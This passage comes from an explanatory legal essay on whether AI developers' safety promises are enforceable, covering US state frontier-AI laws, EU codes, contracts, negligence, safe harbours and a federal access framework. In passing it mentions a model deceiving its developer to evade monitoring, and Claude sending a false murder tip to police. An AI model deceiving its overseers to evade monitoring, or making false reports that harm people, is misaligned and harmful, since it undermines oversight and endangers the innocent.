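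New York's RAISE Act, as amended by *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), and Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), follow the same pattern. In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws a de facto national standard, because developers will offer their models in these states as well as elsewhere.

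| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish and follow a framework | Since January 2026 | From January 2027, with a framework "in detail" | From January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
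| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

If the developer put "we test every model before release" in its framework, releasing a model untested would violate California law. Even if the sentence appeared only on its website, the developer could be liable, because all three laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. Statements are exempt if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments by the time it releases a new model, so a skipped assessment would be noticeable.

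These laws cover only catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon that kills more than 50 people. A developer that skipped its tests for hiring bias would not violate them. Developers must report only critical safety incidents, which generally involve death, injury or catastrophic damage, but also include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The false murder tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police would probably not have counted.

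The developer also decides how strict its framework is. The laws require it to describe its risk thresholds and safeguards, but they do not set a threshold or require the developer to stop when it reaches one. The developer can weaken the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The fines are small, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue. New York's legislature originally set them ten times higher, at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

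Illinois's audits will make it harder for a developer to ignore its framework. The auditor will see unredacted documents, examine the developer's internal controls and describe any material departures from the law's requirements. The developer pays the auditor, but payment cannot depend on the result, and the developer must publish the report with appropriate redactions. But the auditor checks compliance, not whether the developer chose a sensible threshold, so a developer could pass the audit even if a reviewer like METR found its evidence of safety inadequate.

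Employees are often the first to know about a skipped test. California and Illinois prohibit developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing these risks if they report violations, and California lets those employees sue over retaliation, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. New York dropped its whistleblower protections and compulsory audits during negotiations, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

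### European codes as proof of compliance

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce severe risks, whether or not the providers have promised to do so. A provider can use the general-purpose AI code of practice to show that it complies. Signing the code is voluntary, but once a company has signed, the European Commission mainly checks whether it follows the code.

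If a signatory released a model without running the evaluations in the code, it would lose this proof of compliance. The Commission could fine it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act. The Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when setting a fine. However, a code does not give the full legal presumption of compliance that comes with an EU harmonised standard.

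A company that declines to sign the code, as Meta did in July 2025, must show that it complies by other adequate means. The Commission suggests that the company compare its own measures with those in the code and explain any gaps. Non-signatories can also expect more requests for information.

The exact wording of the code therefore matters. In its report on risk responsibilities, the European Commission interprets the code as lawyers interpret legislation, by the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding law and the purpose of the provision.

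The EU's separate code on marking and labelling AI-generated content covers both deployers and providers, and can help them show that they comply with Article 50. The retailer could use the code to label a recruitment video with an AI-generated chief executive. If it used its own method instead, it would have to be ready to show that viewers could recognise the video as artificial. Neither code helps the retailer prove that its ranking tool is fair.

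### Contracts

A developer's safety policy can bind its customers if the developer makes it part of the contract. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025, for example, prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including employment, without human review. If a hiring vendor built its tool on an OpenAI model under those terms and let the tool reject applicants without human review, OpenAI could cut off the vendor's access. The vendor will usually include such restrictions in its contract with the retailer that uses the tool.

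A rejected applicant normally cannot enforce these terms, because she is not a party to the contract. The developer can, but it may not know how a customer's customer uses the model, and it earns money from that use.

The retailer can also use a contract to make its vendor's public promises enforceable. If the vendor advertises that it tests every model before release, that promise may not be binding on its own. Many business contracts state that the written document is the entire agreement, which can exclude anything on the vendor's website. The retailer should therefore put the promise in the contract and define "test". The vendor could agree to run each new version on an agreed set of applications and send the results 14 days before the version goes live. If the vendor misses a test, the retailer could withhold payment or end the contract.

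This protects the retailer only if it can negotiate such a clause, notices the breach and is willing to act on it.

### Evidence of reasonable care

In a negligence case, the developer's statement would be evidence that it knew testing was practical and important. An injured person could argue that a careful company would have done the testing the developer said it always did. The three new state laws leave such claims open because they preserve duties and remedies under other law, although New York's and Illinois's expressly create no private right to sue over violations of the statutes themselves.

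Commitments by many companies can also influence what a court expects of companies that made none. If most leading developers test for a danger before release, a competitor that does not will find it harder to defend itself. But an industry cannot protect itself from liability by agreeing to do little. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm, because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may have "unduly lagged" in adopting available precautions.

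American courts generally do not treat a company's internal rules as the legal standard of care, partly because that would punish companies for setting themselves stricter rules than the law does. The injured person must also show that the promised test would probably have revealed the fault, so the broken promise does not establish the cause of her injury if no known test could have detected the defect.

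RAISE expressly lets a large developer argue that another person or company, possibly the deployer, caused the harm. If a hospital had modified a model's safety settings, for instance, the developer might blame the modification, and the hospital would need records of what it changed and why.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour gives companies a legal benefit for following a named standard. Texas's AI law protects a company that discovers its own violation through testing or feedback. It also protects a company that finds a violation through internal review while substantially complying with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised risk framework. On a literal reading, following the NIST profile is not enough, because the company must also find the violation.

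A company could benefit from this rule by testing its systems, but not by merely claiming to test them. The protection is narrow because Texas's ban covers only intentional discrimination, and routine tests will rarely reveal intent. The safe harbour also does not block claims under federal discrimination law.

California considered a much broader safe harbour. An early version of SB 813 in 2025 would have given developers a defence against injury claims if an approved private body had certified their models. The bill then changed repeatedly. *SB 813* (2026), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a version in which a state commission would have written two levels of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and one for advanced safety.

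The governor signed a more modest law on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains no commission and no immunity. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for recognising "independent verification organisations", which assess the risks of AI systems. No company has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit done under a standard identified through the scheme is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

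The remaining rule therefore treats an audit as evidence. A company can cite it, but the injured person can still argue that it was superficial or that the company ignored its findings. This seems a sensible compromise, since a certificate that barred lawsuits would protect companies even when the certifier had missed an obvious danger. However, companies have less reason to pay for an audit that doesn't bar lawsuits.

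The rule covers harm from the "use" of AI, so it applies to deployers too. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told the publication that businesses looking for an outside assessor will see their options more clearly. A recognised organisation could eventually audit the retailer's ranking tool, but the retailer should not wait until 2028 to test it.

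### The federal access framework

Voluntary cooperation with the US government can also become hard to refuse even when no statute requires it. Executive Order 14409, signed by President Trump on 2 June 2026, told national security agencies to build a classified benchmark for AI models' hacking abilities. According to *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026), the agencies were then to design a framework through which developers could voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model qualified. The government would get access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

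Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted organisations. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said this process should not become "the long-term default".

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. This is a persuasive description of the pressure on developers, because one that has seen a competitor lose two products in a day has a strong reason to seek approval first, whatever the order calls the process.

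*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) reports that the administration did not finish the framework until early August, so the June events are weaker evidence about the framework itself. They show that the government was willing to use other powers, but they do not show what happens to a developer that declines to take part. The framework remains unpublished, so outsiders cannot check which models it covers or what a developer has to do.

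An ordinary licensing law would at least state the criteria for approval, and would usually set a deadline and grant a right of appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticises the government for intervening arbitrarily and after the model's release. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight, but Stopped at the Trailhead* that the order contains the basis of a workable system but should have made it mandatory. These criticisms are compatible, since a published, mandatory rule would bind the government as well as the developers.

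A developer that advertises "we test every model before release" may therefore need to do more than pass its own tests before it can release a model. For the retailer, the main risk is losing a model at short notice. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days. If the retailer's hiring tool had depended on one of them, the retailer would have had to switch to a replacement model and test it, or hire without the tool during that time.

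### Whether liability discourages promises

Companies may promise less if every public promise can lead to a lawsuit. Suppose a developer makes an extra $3 million a year in profit by saying "we test every model before release", and estimates a 5% chance of missing a test in a given year. If a missed test leads to a $1 million fine, the expected cost is $50,000 a year, and the developer keeps the statement. If investors could recover $200 million, the expected cost is $10 million a year, and the developer would do better to delete the statement than to keep it without reducing the risk of a missed test.

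The developer can also become more reliable. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an extra check costs $500,000 a year and cuts the chance of a missed test to 0.5%, which lowers the expected liability to $1 million. The developer then keeps $1.5 million of the benefit, so it does best to keep its promise and pay for the check. Liability therefore improves safety when reliability is affordable, but leads developers to make no promise when it isn't.

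Outside AI, a lawsuit over Nike's public statements seems to have reduced the company's disclosures for a while but did not end them. In 2002 California's Supreme Court ruled that Nike could face a false advertising claim over its statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike settled in 2003 for $1.5 million and announced that it would not publish its corporate responsibility report for 2002. It resumed reporting in 2005 and disclosed the locations of more than 700 factories.

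A reader of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* made the same objection to that law, arguing that its ban on misleading statements gives AI companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. Legislators had already softened the bill. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the changes included an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith and a reduction in the maximum fine, which had been $10 million. The exception protects a developer that honestly misjudges a risk, but probably not one that knows it skipped a test.

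Companies can also limit their liability by putting their ambitions and their legal obligations in different documents. Anthropic, for example, has its Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate, weaker compliance framework. The duty to comply applies to the framework that a developer publishes under the law, so a company has a reason to keep demanding promises out of it. That may be prudent drafting rather than bad faith, but the binding document can then commit a company to less than it says it will do.

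Requiring every large developer to publish a framework partly solves the problem, because a company that stays silent can also be fined. Companies can still write vaguely, though. New York's requirement to describe the framework "in detail" should help if the state enforces it, and Illinois's auditors may find it hard to confirm compliance with a meaningless statement.

The EU's approach is better, because a company that refuses to sign the code still has the underlying duty. Mandatory outside testing would go further. In a June 2026 essay quoted in an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for qualified third parties to test all models above a computing threshold. He wants authorities to be able to block models that fail. Under such a law, a developer could not gain by deleting "we test every model before release"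 from its website, and a careful developer would not lose sales to one that skipped the tests. Companies could still promise more than the law requires, and the law should let them revise those promises openly if a test turns out to be useless.

### What this means for the retailer

The frontier laws do not apply to the retailer. Illinois's law, for example, does not target tools ordinary companies create or adapt for themselves, according to Thompson Coburn's *Illinois’s New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). These laws may still affect what the retailer can ask of its vendors. In *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Shumaker expects the new disclosures and audits to change vendor contracts and the checks buyers make.

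The retailer's own promises carry more legal risk. Suppose it states on its careers page, "we test our hiring tool for bias every year", and then skips the test in 2028. Applicants may struggle to use consumer law because they are not buying anything. They could still present the statement in a discrimination case, particularly in California, where anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant evidence. If the retailer is publicly listed and repeats the claim to investors, securities law also applies, although a missed test of one hiring tool would seldom move its share price.

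Instead of removing the sentence, the retailer can safely replace it with one that its records support, such as "In March 2027 we tested the tool on 10,000 past applications and compared the results by age and sex." If it also promises to repeat the test each year, someone should track the date and have the authority to suspend the tool if the test does not happen.
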